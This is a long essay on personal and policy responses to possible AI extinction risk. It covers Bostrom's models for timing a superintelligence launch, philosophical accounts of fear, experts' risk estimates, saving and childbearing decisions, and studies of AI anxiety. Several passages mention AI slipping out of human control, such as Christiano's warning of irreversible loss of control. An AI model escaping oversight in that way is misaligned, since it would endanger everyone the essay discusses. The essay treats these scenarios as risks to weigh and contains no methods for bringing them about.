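His simplest model has two options: launch superintelligence now or never. Without it, the average person has about 40 years left. If the launch goes well, everyone's yearly risk of death falls to that of a healthy 20-year-old and stays there, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If it goes badly, everyone dies at once. With *x* as the chance of disaster, launching raises life expectancy when

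(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any *x* below about 97%. The result depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence only raised life expectancy from 40 years to 60, the limit would be 33%.

The highest acceptable risk of 97% also depends on counting a year of life in the distant future as much as a year now. In his later models, Bostrom tries a pure time preference of 3% a year. At that rate, the 1,400 expected years are worth about 33 years of life today and the original 40 are worth about 18, so the highest acceptable risk falls to 44%.

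### Why age and illness matter

People could also wait while researchers make AI safer. In Bostrom's timing model, *m*₀ is the yearly risk of death before superintelligence (1/40 for the average person) and *m*₁ is the risk afterwards (1/1,400). The chance of disaster starts at *p*₀ and shrinks at a continuous rate *r*. Ignoring time preference, the best time to wait is

*t** = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*₀(*m*₀ + *r*)/(*m*₀ − *m*₁)],

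and if the result is zero or less, the best choice is to launch immediately. The formula finds the point at which another year of safety research would save fewer expected years of life than people would lose by dying while they wait.

If the chance of disaster starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year (*r* = 0.105), the average person should want to wait about eight months. If it starts at 50%, the best wait is 9.4 years. The best wait tends to be shorter when safety progress is very slow, because waiting achieves little, or very fast, because a short wait achieves enough.

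Bostrom argues that old and sick people should generally want an earlier launch than young and healthy people, because they are more likely to die during the delay. We can calculate how much earlier by putting different life expectancies into his formula, again assuming the risk falls by a tenth each year.

| Person | Years left on average | Best wait if the risk starts at 50% | Should launch at once if the starting risk is below |
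|---|---|---|---|
| 20-year-old | 60 | 12.7 years | 13% |
| Average person alive today | 40 | 9.4 years | 19% |
| Ruth, aged 58 | 25 | 5.8 years | 27% |
| 80-year-old | 9 | None | 51% |
| Seriously ill person | 3 | None | 76% |

This formula, like the simple one for the chance of living to see AGI, assumes a constant risk of death. It therefore overstates how much a 20-year-old loses by waiting, so the true gap between young and old is probably wider than in the table.

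In Epicurus's argument, Ruth's belief that she won't live to see advanced AI is a reason not to care about when it arrives, but in Bostrom's model the same belief is a reason to care a great deal, because she may die shortly before a treatment that would have saved her.

Old people may also care about their grandchildren, who have more time to wait. Bostrom accepts this but notes that young people care about their parents and grandparents too, and he expects the two effects to roughly cancel out. He also considers the view that people who reach about 70 have had a full life and gain little from living longer. That would favour a later launch, because the young would have most to lose. He rejects the view, partly because old age might no longer involve illness and loneliness. He cites a study in which more than two-thirds of hospital patients aged 80 and over would give up at most one month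 of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health.

Bostrom's more detailed models assume that safety research will go fastest just after AGI exists, when researchers can study the real system. In these models, the best course is often to reach AGI quickly and then pause for a few months or years before using it widely. He says this is not a policy recommendation, and he lists many ways a pause could backfire, such as driving the work into secret military programmes.

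### What the critics answer

The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström is 58, like Ruth, and has followed Bostrom's work for years. In *Full speed ahead!*, he calls the direction of Bostrom's paper abhorrent and complains that it ignores what people want. He expects that if you asked ordinary people what risk of dying in an AI apocalypse they would accept for a chance to live to 1,000, most would think the question mad and hardly any would say as much as 1%. He also objects that Bostrom never mentions consent, and thinks nobody should build superintelligence unless a solid majority of the world's population agrees.

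Bostrom's models allow for some caution, since one version gives each extra year of life less value than the one before. With a 3% time preference and life twice as good after the launch, this lengthens the best wait before launch from 6.7 to 8.4 years when the risk starts at 50% and falls by a tenth each year. But this version can't represent someone who would refuse the gamble whatever the benefit, or who thinks nobody has the right to take it for her.

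On the forum LessWrong, one of several critics of Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* noted that its simplest model treats a 97% chance that everyone dies the same as a certainty that 97% of people die and the other 3% live for 1,400 years. Most people would find the second outcome monstrous. The first seems even worse to anyone who cares about humanity's future, because it would probably leave nobody alive. Bostrom replied that the model shows only when life expectancy rises, not which risks are acceptable.

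Other readers said Bostrom had left out important possibilities, such as AI causing suffering worse than death, the rich keeping the new treatments for themselves, or medicine extending lives without superintelligence. He agreed that better longevity medicine would be a reason to wait longer, but he thought progress in it had been slow so far.

The deepest disagreement is about whether to leave out future people. One critic argued that leaving them out settles the answer in advance, and that by the same reasoning, earlier generations should have staked humanity's survival on tiny chances of immortality. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) had already found that people who care only about their own survival should accept riskier gambles with AI than would be rational for humanity as a whole. Bostrom answered that he doesn't endorse the person-affecting view as the whole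 truth, but thinks it may be part of a more plausible view and so worth working out separately.

But even a model that counts only existing people should include everything those people care about. Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, made this point in the comments, noting that people want their children to have happy lives and the world not to end. Bostrom's calculations largely leave out these wishes, which are central to how people value their own lives if Scheffler is right.

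One commenter thought these wishes were fairly weak, citing falling birth rates and a study by Schubert and colleagues in which people who were asked directly did not find human extinction uniquely bad. Another replied that governments plan decades ahead for climate change and centuries ahead for nuclear waste. Neither kind of evidence is very good. People have fewer children for many reasons, and a government can plan for nuclear waste without its voters thinking much about the people who will live near it.

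However, even a fairly weak concern for future people makes a large difference. One reader recalculated Bostrom's results for people willing to give up 10% of their life expectancy for later generations. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, a purely self-interested person would wait eight months before the launch and could expect to live another 1,120 years. Someone willing to give up 10% would wait 11 years and could still expect 1,008. The longer wait would reduce the chance that the launch kills everyone from about 19% to about 6%.

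## When is worry about an uncertain risk reasonable, and when is it useful?

Suppose a student lies awake three nights a week over a one-in-a-thousand chance of extinction from AI, and tells two friends. One says AI isn't that dangerous, and the other says lying awake won't make it any safer.

The philosophers Justin D'Arms and Daniel Jacobson argued in 2000 that people often confuse these two kinds of criticism. An emotion is *fitting* if it represents its object correctly, as amusement does when a joke is funny. A sexist joke may still be funny, even if it would be wrong to laugh and laughing would make others think less of you. D'Arms and Jacobson call it the "moralistic fallacy" to conclude that an emotion doesn't fit because it would be wrong to feel it.

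AI could be dangerous even if worrying about it makes people miserable, and a real danger wouldn't mean that everyone ought to be afraid. In a review of D'Arms and Jacobson's book *Rational Sentimentalism*, Olson (2023) notes that on their view even virtuous people won't fear everything that merits fear.

### When fear fits

Blatter (2025), in *A Paradox of Past-Directed Fear*, starts from the common view that fear is fitting when there is a non-trivial chance of harm to something we value. We should feel reassured if the harm is practically impossible, while dread or despair would fit better than fear if it is certain. Philosophers usually add that fear should be proportionate to the danger.

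The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on emotion gives fear of flying as an example of fear that doesn't fit, because accidents are so rare. The chance of dying on a commercial flight is well below one in a million, so the student's estimate for AI is more than a thousand times higher. If his estimate is right, some fear fits. It is much harder to say whether three bad nights a week are in proportion, and Olson complains that D'Arms and Jacobson never make clear how we can find out what is fitting.

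Fear can also be reasonable without being fitting. The encyclopedia's example is a swimmer who sees a realistic, remote-controlled model shark. She is in no danger but has excellent evidence that she is. If AI turns out to have been safe all along, people who believed the warnings of September 2026 will have been in the same position.

Blatter describes a harder case, in which your broker phones to say that the stock market has crashed, and your battery dies before she can say more. Your money is already either lost or safe, so there is no longer any real chance of losing it, yet fear seems perfectly reasonable. Some of the uncertainty about AI may be like this. How hard it is to control a superintelligence could be a settled fact that nobody knows yet, in which case a 10% risk estimate partly expresses our ignorance. Blatter solves this by defining fitting fear in terms of what good evidence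 would support. This makes it easier for worriers to judge whether their fear is fitting, because they can examine the evidence before they know the outcome.

### What anxiety is good for

In *The Anxious Mind*, Kurth (2018) defends anxiety as a response to "problematic uncertainty", an unclear situation that may be threatening. Anxiety makes us cautious and prompts us to look for information, whereas fear makes us want to flee or freeze, neither of which helps against AI.

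One of Kurth's examples is the neurosurgeon Henry Marsh, who has operated on more than 400 brains and still gets anxious. If his anxiety rises while he is deciding whether to cut away more of a tumour and risk damaging healthy tissue, he stops. Another example is John Woolman, an eighteenth-century American whose employer told him to write a bill of sale for an enslaved woman. He wrote it, but felt so uneasy that he told his employer and the buyer that slavery was inconsistent with Christianity. Kurth thinks such unease is admirable as well as useful, because it shows that a person understands how much a decision matters.

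Kurth accepts that anxiety often goes wrong, and cites a review that found it mostly harms performance when people are being judged, as in exams. But mild anxiety seems to help with some tasks. In 1908 the psychologists Yerkes and Dodson found that moderately anxious animals did better at a simple task than calm ones.

Marsh could decide to put down his scalpel, and Woolman could decide to protest. Ruth has no such control over AI. Her anxiety would still be useful if it led her to read about the subject for a few evenings, change her mind about how likely extinction is, and decide whether to write to her representative or give money to a research group. If she is still anxious a year later and has nothing new to learn or decide, Kurth's argument no longer gives her a reason to value the feeling.

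The Stoics would have advised against worrying about what AI companies decide. Epictetus, who taught in the first and second centuries AD, divided everything into what is up to us and what isn't. He thought we should care only about the first group, which includes our judgements and choices. The second includes our health, our property and other people's behaviour, and an AI company's decisions clearly belong there too.

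The full Stoic theory is hard to accept. According to the encyclopedia, the Stoics held that a person who fears a tiger falsely judges that her life is important, whereas a wise person would care only about virtue. On this view, fear of extinction is always mistaken, because extinction isn't truly bad. Most people who quote the Stoics today want only the practical advice that worrying about what you can't control is pointless.

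Control comes in degrees, though. A safety researcher at an AI company has some influence over what happens, a voter has a little, and a large group of voters may have a lot. If each voter in that group decides they can't affect the outcome, the group loses its influence. People also often don't know what they can affect until they look into it, and anxiety can prompt them to do so.

The Stoics gave a partial answer by comparing a good person to an archer who does everything she can to shoot straight but doesn't stake her happiness on hitting the target, since a gust of wind may carry the arrow away. Ruth could campaign for AI safety in the same spirit. This advice is compatible with Kurth's if anxiety prompts her to start campaigning and she can then let the anxiety go. But many people can't stop feeling anxious once they have started to act.

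### Reacting to how bad it would be

Fear can also mislead people about how much worry a danger deserves. When emotions are strong, people tend to react to how bad an outcome would be and ignore how likely it is. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein named this "probability neglect."

*Probability Neglect* (Sunstein, 2002) describes an experiment in which people said how much they would pay to avoid taking part in a study that carried some risk. When the risk was a $20 penalty, the median person would pay $1 to avoid a 1% chance and $18 to avoid a 99% chance. When it was a painful but harmless electric shock, the figures were $7 and $10, so people would pay less than one and a half times as much to avoid a shock that was 99 times as likely.

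Sunstein then asked 83 law students how much they would pay to remove a cancer risk from drinking water. A tenfold increase in the risk raised the average payment by 173% when the question described the cancer plainly, but by only 81% when it described the cancer as gruesome and intensely painful. The groups were small enough that chance could explain this difference, but neither payment came close to rising tenfold.

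Probability may affect worry even less than it affects spending. In a study of risky investments that Sunstein cites, the odds of a loss changed how much people would pay but barely changed how worried they felt. A person could therefore reason well about AI and act sensibly on their conclusion, yet feel just as bad about a 1% risk as about a 10% risk.

People also make the opposite error and treat a small risk as no risk. When researchers told people that the chance of dying in a car accident was 0.00000025 per trip, 90% said they wouldn't wear a seat belt. But someone who makes two trips a day for 68 years makes about 50,000 trips, and the chance of dying on one of them is about 1.2%.

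In Sunstein's usual examples, such as abandoned waste sites, experts think the danger is tiny and the public doesn't. AI is different because many experts think the danger is large. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 10% and is very worried isn't neglecting probability. The student might be, and he could check by asking himself whether he would sleep better if he came to believe that the chance was one in ten thousand. If he wouldn't, his worry depends on how terrible extinction would be and hardly at all on how likely he thinks it is.

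Sunstein allows an exception when nobody can put a probability on a danger. It may then make sense to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Some people would say this applies to AI. But the rule gives little guidance if every option could end in extinction. Without advanced AI, for example, humanity might fail to stop an engineered disease that AI could have helped to defeat. To choose between such options, we would need at least a rough idea of the probabilities.

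### How far apart the experts are

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science (work on making AI systems do what people intend) at Anthropic, put the chance of extinction within a decade at more than 10%. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Hubinger also said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence.

Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI with human feedback, had long expected AI to develop fairly gradually and safely. According to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026), he said in September that he now saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term, and he warned that most people could die. His statement is hard to compare with Hubinger's because Christiano gave no number and because people could lose control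 of AI without everyone dying.

Other people who know the field think the danger is tiny. In one online discussion, a man who works on AI safety wrote that everyone was more likely than not to be dead within 20 years. A woman who works with AI put the chance of superintelligence within 20 years at about 1%, and the chance that it would then kill everyone at about 5%. Multiplying the two gives 0.05%, which is at most a thousandth of his estimate.

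Most of that gap comes from her 1%, which is very hard to reconcile with the dates experts now give for AGI. If she raised it to 50% and kept the 5%, her estimate would rise fiftyfold, to 2.5%. People who seem to disagree about whether AI is deadly may mainly disagree about when AGI will arrive.

Someone with no view of her own has no neutral way to combine estimates as far apart as 50% and 0.05%. The ordinary average is about 25%. The geometric mean, which multiplies the two numbers and takes the square root, is about 1.6%. Forecasters use both methods, and here the results differ by a factor of 16.

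The numbers themselves are also soft. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, has put the chance of catastrophic harm within 20 years at 20%, but he called such figures "gut feelings", according to Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?*

### What the 3% figure measures

People who think the warnings are exaggerated can point to a survey of AI researchers in which only 3% named existential risk when asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), who report this result in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, call it a corrective to the attention given to long-term, speculative dangers.

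The figure shows how researchers rank their worries, but not how likely they think extinction is, because they weren't asked that. If 100 researchers all put the chance at 10%, 97 of them could still name misinformation, job losses or something else, perhaps because they have already seen it happen. If all 100 put the chance at one in a million, three could still name extinction because nothing else would be as bad. The result would be 3% in both cases.

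The 3% also looks larger next to the other answers. Only 10.6% of the 3,718 respondents named malicious use, the most common worry, while 3.4% named existential risk and another 4.0% named alignment and control, which is closely related. The researchers' answers were spread across some 50 categories, so any one worry was likely to have a small share.

The paper came out in March 2026, but the answers date from June and July 2024. Only about 5% of the people invited completed the survey, and those who did may not be typical. Researchers who thought AGI was inevitable were more likely to name existential risk or alignment (5%) than those who didn't (1%), so the overall share could well be higher now if more researchers think AGI is inevitable.

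O'Donovan and colleagues chose not to ask for probabilities because they think probabilities hide how uncertain and varied researchers' views are. Karanam, who sorted most of the answers by hand, writes in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that the answers were valuable for showing how researchers see the risks, not for "their predictive power".

An earlier survey, from 2023, did ask for probabilities. Of the 2,778 AI researchers who took part, between 38% and 51%, depending on how the question was worded, gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction. O'Donovan and colleagues object that this survey treated researchers as if they had special knowledge of the future, and that an organisation focused on existential risk ran it. These are reasons to distrust the exact numbers, but the two surveys don't contradict each other, because a researcher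 can think that extinction has a 10% chance and still worry most about something else.

### Comparing the risk with other ways to die

A risk from AI of, say, 1% is easier to judge when compared with the risk of dying from everything else. In recent US life tables, the chance of dying within ten years is about 1.8% for a 30-year-old and 25% for a 70-year-old, averaged over men and women. If *m* is this ordinary risk, *a* is the risk from AI, and the two are independent, the total risk of dying is 1 − (1 − *m*)(1 − *a*).

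| Ten-year risk from AI | Total risk at 30 | Total risk at 70 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.8% | 25% |
| 0.1% | 1.9% | 25.1% |
| 1% | 2.8% | 25.8% |
| 10% | 11.6% | 32.5% |

A 0.1% risk of being killed by AI in the next ten years would hardly change anyone's chance of surviving the decade. A 1% risk would raise a 30-year-old's chance of dying by more than half but make little difference to a 70-year-old's. If Hubinger is right, AI is over five times as likely to kill a 30-year-old in that time as all other causes together, while a 70-year-old is still more likely to die from illness or an accident. Ruth, who is 58, has an ordinary risk of a little over 10%, so Hubinger's figure would roughly double her risk.

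This comparison might calm some people, though probably not completely. Most 70-year-olds live with a one-in-four chance of dying within ten years and still plan holidays. But Sunstein describes experiments in which people saw nuclear waste as far more threatening than radon, a natural radioactive gas, even when the risk was the same. The difference in perceived threat was as large as if the waste had been about 4,000 times as dangerous, or almost 2,000 times when researchers also showed people how the risk compared with normal levels.

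The comparison also covers only a person's own death. A parent can reasonably fear extinction more than an equal risk to her life alone, because extinction would kill her children too.

A risk that is small for each person can be large for a government. Sunstein gives the example of a 1 in 500,000 risk, which one person can sensibly ignore but will kill about 400 people if 200 million are exposed to it. In a world of about 8 billion people, a 0.1% chance of extinction means 8 million expected deaths. The student could therefore be right that governments should spend a great deal on preventing extinction and still have little reason to fear for his own life.

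### Planning for several futures

Some people act on their worry by changing their own lives. They stop saving for retirement, or they decide not to have children.

In 2023 the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote a long piece of advice for such people. He thought that AGI, if someone built it fairly soon, would very likely kill everyone, but he was unsure when or whether that would happen. He advised people to choose a life that would go reasonably well in several different futures, including one in which not much changes.

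Mowshowitz argued that people give up a lot by abandoning a normal life and get little in return. A person who spends her savings can have a wonderful month, but each extra month of fun adds less, and she may have to live with the consequences for decades. Borrowing heavily has the same problem, since a loan due in 2033 must be repaid unless the world has ended by then. He also pointed out that religious groups who expected Judgment Day on a certain date had often made poor decisions, even given what they believed.

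Ruth has a good case for saving even if there is a 20% chance that AI makes her savings worthless before she retires. At 5% a year above inflation, $10,000 grows to about $43,200 in 30 years. With a 20% chance of being worth nothing, its expected value is about $34,600, the same as if it had earned 4.2% a year with no such risk.

We can also work out how much less a younger worker should save. Assume that each doubling of her spending makes her equally better off, whether she is going from $20,000 to $40,000 a year or from $40,000 to $80,000. If she would save a share *s* of her income without the risk from AI, and her savings keep their value with probability *q*, the best share to save is

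*qs*/(1 − *s* + *qs*).

| Chance that savings become worthless | Best share of income to save |
|---|---|
| None | 15% |
| 1% | 14.9% |
| 20% | 12.4% |
| 50% | 8.1% |
| 90% | 1.7% |

A 20% chance that savings will be worthless is a reason to save about a sixth less. Only someone who is nearly certain of it should almost stop saving. Stopping is expensive if the worry turns out to be wrong. At a 5% annual return, someone who skips saving $5,000 a year between the ages of 30 and 40 will have about $213,000 less at 65.

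A 34-year-old reader was unconvinced by Mowshowitz's advice. He expected AGI in his lifetime and thought it would either destroy humanity or make almost everyone much richer. Since he wouldn't need a pension either way, he had started saving less and doing things he had been putting off. Years later, another reader objected that the normal futures Mowshowitz had described, in which AI stops improving or regulation keeps it out of most of the economy, now seemed much less likely.

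These objections are good, but they leave out abnormal futures in which people still need money. For example, AI could take most people's jobs while the profits go to owners of shares and land. Mowshowitz wrote that in some of these futures, already having savings would be very important. Suppose the worker thinks there is a 20% chance that her savings become worthless, and another 20% chance that she loses her income and each dollar saved matters twice as much. On average, a dollar of savings then matters 0.2 × 0 + 0.2 × 2 + 0.6 × 1 = 1 times as much as before, so she should go on saving 15%.

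People can mean what they say about AI risk and still live much as before, though others sometimes treat ordinary behaviour as proof that they don't. CyrilB (2025) asked a forum where many people worry about AI, *Are you living in accordance with your stated AI timelines?* One of the few who replied, a university teacher, thought there was a high risk that AI or something else would soon threaten humanity, but he would carry on as before because he already loved his family and his job. Another thought that "99% business as usual" would be good enough for most people for several years.

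Their answers are consistent. Someone who sincerely believes there is a 20% chance of disaster should save 12.4% of her income instead of 15%, a difference nobody would notice. If a person claims to be 90% sure of disaster and still puts the full 15% into her pension, we have more reason to doubt her sincerity.

### Whether to have children

Saving is an easy case because people can save a little less, whereas having a child is an all-or-nothing decision. The child would also bear most of the risk and can't agree to it beforehand.

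Mowshowitz advised having children anyway. He thought children make life better even if the world then ends, and he would rather exist briefly than not at all. Several readers disagreed. One didn't want children who would die early. Another feared a future worse than death, in which AI keeps people alive and suffering.

If the risk from AI is 10% per decade and stays constant, a baby born today has about an 83% chance of reaching 18 without an AI catastrophe. If it is 1% per decade, the chance is about 98%. In the online discussion about extinction within 20 years, one participant noted that for most of history about half of all children died before they were 15, and people still had families. Another replied that those parents had expected their children to grow up, and that having a child you expect to die young is different. At 83%, parents would still expect their child to grow up, so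 the reply applies much more strongly to the man who thought extinction was more likely than not.

Two people can agree on a probability of 83% and still disagree about whether a short, happy life is worth starting. One participant said he would want his parents to have had him even if they had known he would die at ten. An opponent thought it wrong to create any human life, and worse to create one that would probably be short.

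Waiting is a third option, but its downside depends heavily on age. A couple aged 25 can wait three years to see whether the danger has grown before deciding whether to have children. A woman of 40 may not be able to have children by then, so if she waits and the danger never materializes, her worry could have kept her from having the family she wanted.

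## Does worry about AI harm wellbeing?

People who are more anxious about AI also tend to report more symptoms of anxiety and depression. Studies have found this in several countries, but none can show that AI anxiety causes the symptoms. They also mostly measured fears about jobs and about learning to use AI, so they provide very little evidence about how worrying about extinction affects people.

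### What the questionnaires measure

Researchers usually measure AI anxiety with the Artificial Intelligence Anxiety Scale, which Wang and Wang first tested in Taiwan. People rate 21 statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree), so total scores run from 21 to 147. The statements fall into four parts, and *Depression and Artificial Intelligence Anxiety Among Chinese University Students* (Jin, Wu and Jin, 2026) gives an example of each.

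| Part | Statements | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Learning | 8 | "Learning to use AI technology/products makes me anxious" |
| Job replacement | 6 | "I worry that AI technology/products will replace some people's jobs" |
| Sociotechnical blindness | 4 | "I worry that AI technology/products may be abused or misused" |
| AI configuration (humanlike AI) | 3 | "I find humanoid AI technology/products terrifying" |

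"Sociotechnical blindness" is an odd name for the third part. The term refers to overlooking how much AI depends on the people who build and run it, but the statements are about misuse, loss of control and other problems AI might cause.

*Translation and validation of the artificial intelligence anxiety scale in German* (Hajek, Zwar and colleagues, 2025) lists all of the scale's 21 statements, and none mentions extinction. The closest are that AI could get out of control and malfunction, and that it could lead to robots acting on their own.

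If the student who lies awake worrying about extinction strongly agreed with all four statements about sociotechnical blindness and strongly disagreed with the other 17, he would score 45, well below the German average of 69.6. An office worker who dreads learning new software and losing her job, but isn't otherwise afraid of AI, could score 105.

Researchers also use the scale in different ways, so two papers on "AI anxiety" may be about rather different fears. *AI anxiety and AI dependence among undergraduates* puts the fear of becoming dependent on AI under sociotechnical blindness, while Hajek and colleagues put it under fears about jobs. *The Relationship Between Career Adaptability and Work Engagement Among Young Chinese Workers* used only five of the scale's statements, all from the parts on learning and jobs.

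### How strong is the link?

In the German study, the largest of the main ones, 3,270 adults aged 18 to 74 filled in the AI anxiety scale and standard mental health questionnaires in January 2025. The average answer was about 3.3 out of 7, on the "disagree" side of neutral, and a tenth of people strongly disagreed with nearly every statement.

AI anxiety had a correlation of 0.34 with symptoms of general anxiety and 0.32 with symptoms of depression. AI anxiety and general anxiety therefore share about 12% of their variation (0.34²). The correlations with life satisfaction (−0.16) and a sense of purpose (−0.21) were weaker. Hajek and colleagues note that the correlation with general anxiety is about as strong as an earlier study found for climate anxiety, and much weaker than others found for fear of war or of Covid.

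Retired people scored higher on AI anxiety (75.0) than people in full-time work (65.9), although they have no job to lose. Hajek and colleagues suggest that retired people may know less about AI. Only about 11% of the people invited completed the survey, and those most afraid of technology may avoid online surveys.

*Mental health in the "era" of artificial intelligence* (Lițan, 2025), the Romanian study of 217 adults that Jo cites, measured *technostress* from AI rather than general worry about it. Technostress is the stress people feel from using technology. The questionnaire covered having to work faster, being connected all the time, struggling to learn new systems, fearing for one's job and facing constant technical change. A person whose technostress was one standard deviation above average (higher than about five in six people) scored roughly 1.6 points higher for anxiety, on a scale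 from 0 to 21.

Anxiety was most strongly linked to technology intruding into private life (0.30) and had almost no link to constant change (0.004). Lițan's results therefore mainly concern the strain of living and working with AI, and they don't cover fear of a distant catastrophe.

In November 2025, Jin and colleagues gave 1,610 Chinese university students the AI anxiety scale and a depression questionnaire to see which symptoms were linked to which fears. They then drew a network connecting any two answers that were still correlated after accounting for all the others. Feeling tired and fearing falling behind in AI connected depression with AI anxiety most strongly. Tired students may well doubt that they can keep up, but this doubt has little to do with human survival.

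*Existential anxiety about artificial intelligence (AI)* (Alkhalifah, Bedaiwi and colleagues, 2024) set out to measure existential fear. It surveyed 300 people in Saudi Arabia in 2023 and reported that 96% feared death in connection with AI. The survey used a general questionnaire about death, fate, emptiness, meaninglessness, guilt and condemnation, with the words "In terms of recent Artificial intelligence development" added before each statement. Nobody answered without those words, so we can't tell how many people would have given the same answers anyway. Nearly half of the respondents said they were unaware of recent AI such as ChatGPT.

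The answers are hard to believe. In the published table, 82% said "no" to the statement "I know life has meaning". The added words may have confused people, or someone may have swapped "yes" and "no" when recording the answers. If they were swapped, about 10% of people often felt anxious when thinking about death, not 90%. I give the 96% figure almost no weight.

| Study | Distant risks | Job fears | Learning or using AI | Correlation with distress |
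|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hajek and colleagues, Germany | Two statements on AI or robots escaping control | Yes | Yes | 0.34 (anxiety), 0.32 (depression) |
| Jin and colleagues, China | The same two statements | Yes | Yes | Reported as links between single answers |
| Lițan, Romania | No | Yes | Yes | 0.34 (anxiety), 0.31 (depression) |
| Alkhalifah and colleagues, Saudi Arabia | Death and meaning, but not extinction | One separate question | Separate questions on awareness and use | Not measured |

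(Lițan's two figures are standardised effects from a statistical model, which can be read here much like correlations.)

### Which comes first, the worry or the distress?

All four studies were cross-sectional, so they can't show whether AI anxiety makes people anxious and depressed or whether anxious people worry about AI as they do about other things.

Several findings fit the second explanation. *From Locus of Control to Fear* reports a 2023 survey of 1,849 Arabic-speaking adults, mostly young women. Respondents who found uncertainty hard to bear were more afraid of robots and AI. Feeling in control of one's own life was not directly linked to that fear.

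Genes may also affect how much people fear AI. *Born to Fear the Machine?* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2025) compared identical and fraternal twins in 162 Chinese pairs. Identical twins, who share more of their genes, were more alike in their negative attitudes towards AI, including AI anxiety, so these attitudes are probably partly heritable. A person's fear of AI may therefore depend partly on a lasting disposition that she had long before ChatGPT. But the study didn't measure general anxiety, so it can't show whether that is the disposition involved.

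The German correlations allow a more direct check. If AI anxiety made people less satisfied with their lives whatever their general level of anxiety, we should still find the link when we compare people who are equally anxious in general. The *partial correlation* estimates what would remain:

(*r*ₐₗ − *r*ₐ₉ × *r*₉ₗ)/√[(1 − *r*ₐ₉²)(1 − *r*₉ₗ²)].

Here *r*ₐₗ is the correlation between AI anxiety and life satisfaction (−0.16), *r*ₐ₉ that between AI anxiety and general anxiety (0.34), and *r*₉ₗ that between general anxiety and life satisfaction (−0.43).

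| AI anxiety and ... | Correlation | Among people equally anxious in general |
|---|---|---|
| Life satisfaction | −0.16 | −0.02 |
| Depression | 0.32 | 0.08 |
| Sense of purpose | −0.21 | −0.10 |

The link with life satisfaction almost disappears, and the link with depression shrinks by three quarters. We would expect this if anxious people fear AI along with many other things, but also if AI anxiety made people more anxious in general, and this then made them unhappy. The calculation doesn't distinguish between these explanations, but it makes it unlikely that AI anxiety does much harm except by raising general anxiety.

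*Unraveling research self-efficacy and concerns as factors associated with psychological distress*, a survey of 1,494 nursing academics, found a similarly weak link. After adjustment for age, gender, experience and confidence in doing research, the partial correlation between concern about AI and distress works out to about 0.07. For confidence in doing research it was −0.31, so distress was much more strongly linked to low confidence than to concern about AI.

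Jin and colleagues tried to work out the direction statistically, using a method that draws arrows between answers and repeating it on 10,000 random resamples of their data. The arrow between tiredness and fear of falling behind pointed from tiredness to fear about 55% of the time, little better than chance. A second arrow pointed from trouble concentrating to fear of humanlike AI 63% of the time. The researchers accept that these arrows can't establish which came first.

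People's mood when they fill in a survey may also affect all their answers, so a student having a terrible week may agree with any gloomy statement, including one about AI. *Social Media Fatigue and Depressive Symptoms Among Chinese University Students* mentions mood as a possible reason for the links it found, and adds that depression may increase worry about AI.

### Using AI is a different matter

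No published study appears to have followed the same people over time to see whether worry about AI or distress came first. The closest studies are about *AI dependence*, which means relying on AI so much that you struggle without it.

Findings conflict on whether dependence on AI leads to psychological distress. *Pathways linking AI dependence to psychological distress* measured students three times and found that those who depended more on AI were more distressed later, partly because they had lower self-esteem. But Jin and colleagues cite a study by Huang and colleagues in which depressed adolescents later became more dependent on AI, while dependence didn't predict depression.

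Neither result is about worry, since a student may have a chatbot write every essay without ever thinking about AI risk, and fear of extinction may lead someone to refuse to use AI at all. *Perceived artificial intelligence dependence and anxiety symptoms among university students*, another three-wave study, also separates dependence from ordinary use, because a student who uses AI often may just be learning efficiently.

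Ordinary use of AI may matter little for distress. In *Artificial intelligence use patterns, attitudes, and psychological distress among medical students*, Sari, İmrek and Tufan (2026) surveyed 249 students at a Turkish medical school, half of whom used AI every day. How often the students used AI did not help explain how distressed they were, but only about a fifth of the school's students took part.

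The warnings of September 2026 gave researchers an unusual chance to study how worry about AI affects wellbeing. Researchers who had measured people's mood, sleep and fear of extinction that August could have measured them again in October and checked whether the people who became more afraid also felt or slept worse. Nobody appears to have published such a comparison yet.

### What therapists heard in autumn 2026

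In an October article in The New York Times, Candice Thompson, a therapist in Silicon Valley, said that discussing fears about AI had become a regular part of her working day. The Week's *AI anxiety has entered the therapy chat* quotes her as saying that she had "never seen an existential threat like this" in a career of more than 17 years. Most of her clients work in the technology industry, but she said that her other clients had these fears too.

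The Arabic version of the article in the newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat describes a 32-year-old mother of three in New Hampshire. After reading predictions of doom and learning that people use AI to make sexual images of others without their consent, she thought about AI almost constantly for several days. She compared the worry to a thorn in her shoe. She has obsessive-compulsive disorder, and said her mind tricks her into believing that she will be safe if she keeps thinking about a danger.

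Her case shows how AI can become the subject of an existing disorder. We can't tell from it whether she would have been well without AI, since she might have fixated on some other danger.

Most of the fears that therapists described were about more immediate things. A Washington Post article appeared in September, about a week after Hubinger's estimate of the chance of extinction spread online. According to the news site Infobae, the article reported that job loss was the most widespread worry. It also quoted Tracy Foose, a psychiatrist who felt "existential terror" when she realised that somebody could copy her face and voice in a video so well that she might believe it herself. Her fear was about identity rather than extinction, so therapists who report "existential" worries may not mean that their clients expect everyone to die.

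AI was already coming up in therapy before the September warnings. Scientific American's *'AI Anxiety' Is on the Rise* quoted a psychologist whose clients worried about privacy, jobs, cheating by students and humans becoming obsolete. Mediafax's *Munca în era AI*, a Romanian account of an earlier CNBC report, quoted a New York psychologist who most often heard people say they feared becoming useless. But Yuxin Sun, a psychologist in Seattle, told The New York Times that some of her clients were very enthusiastic about AI.

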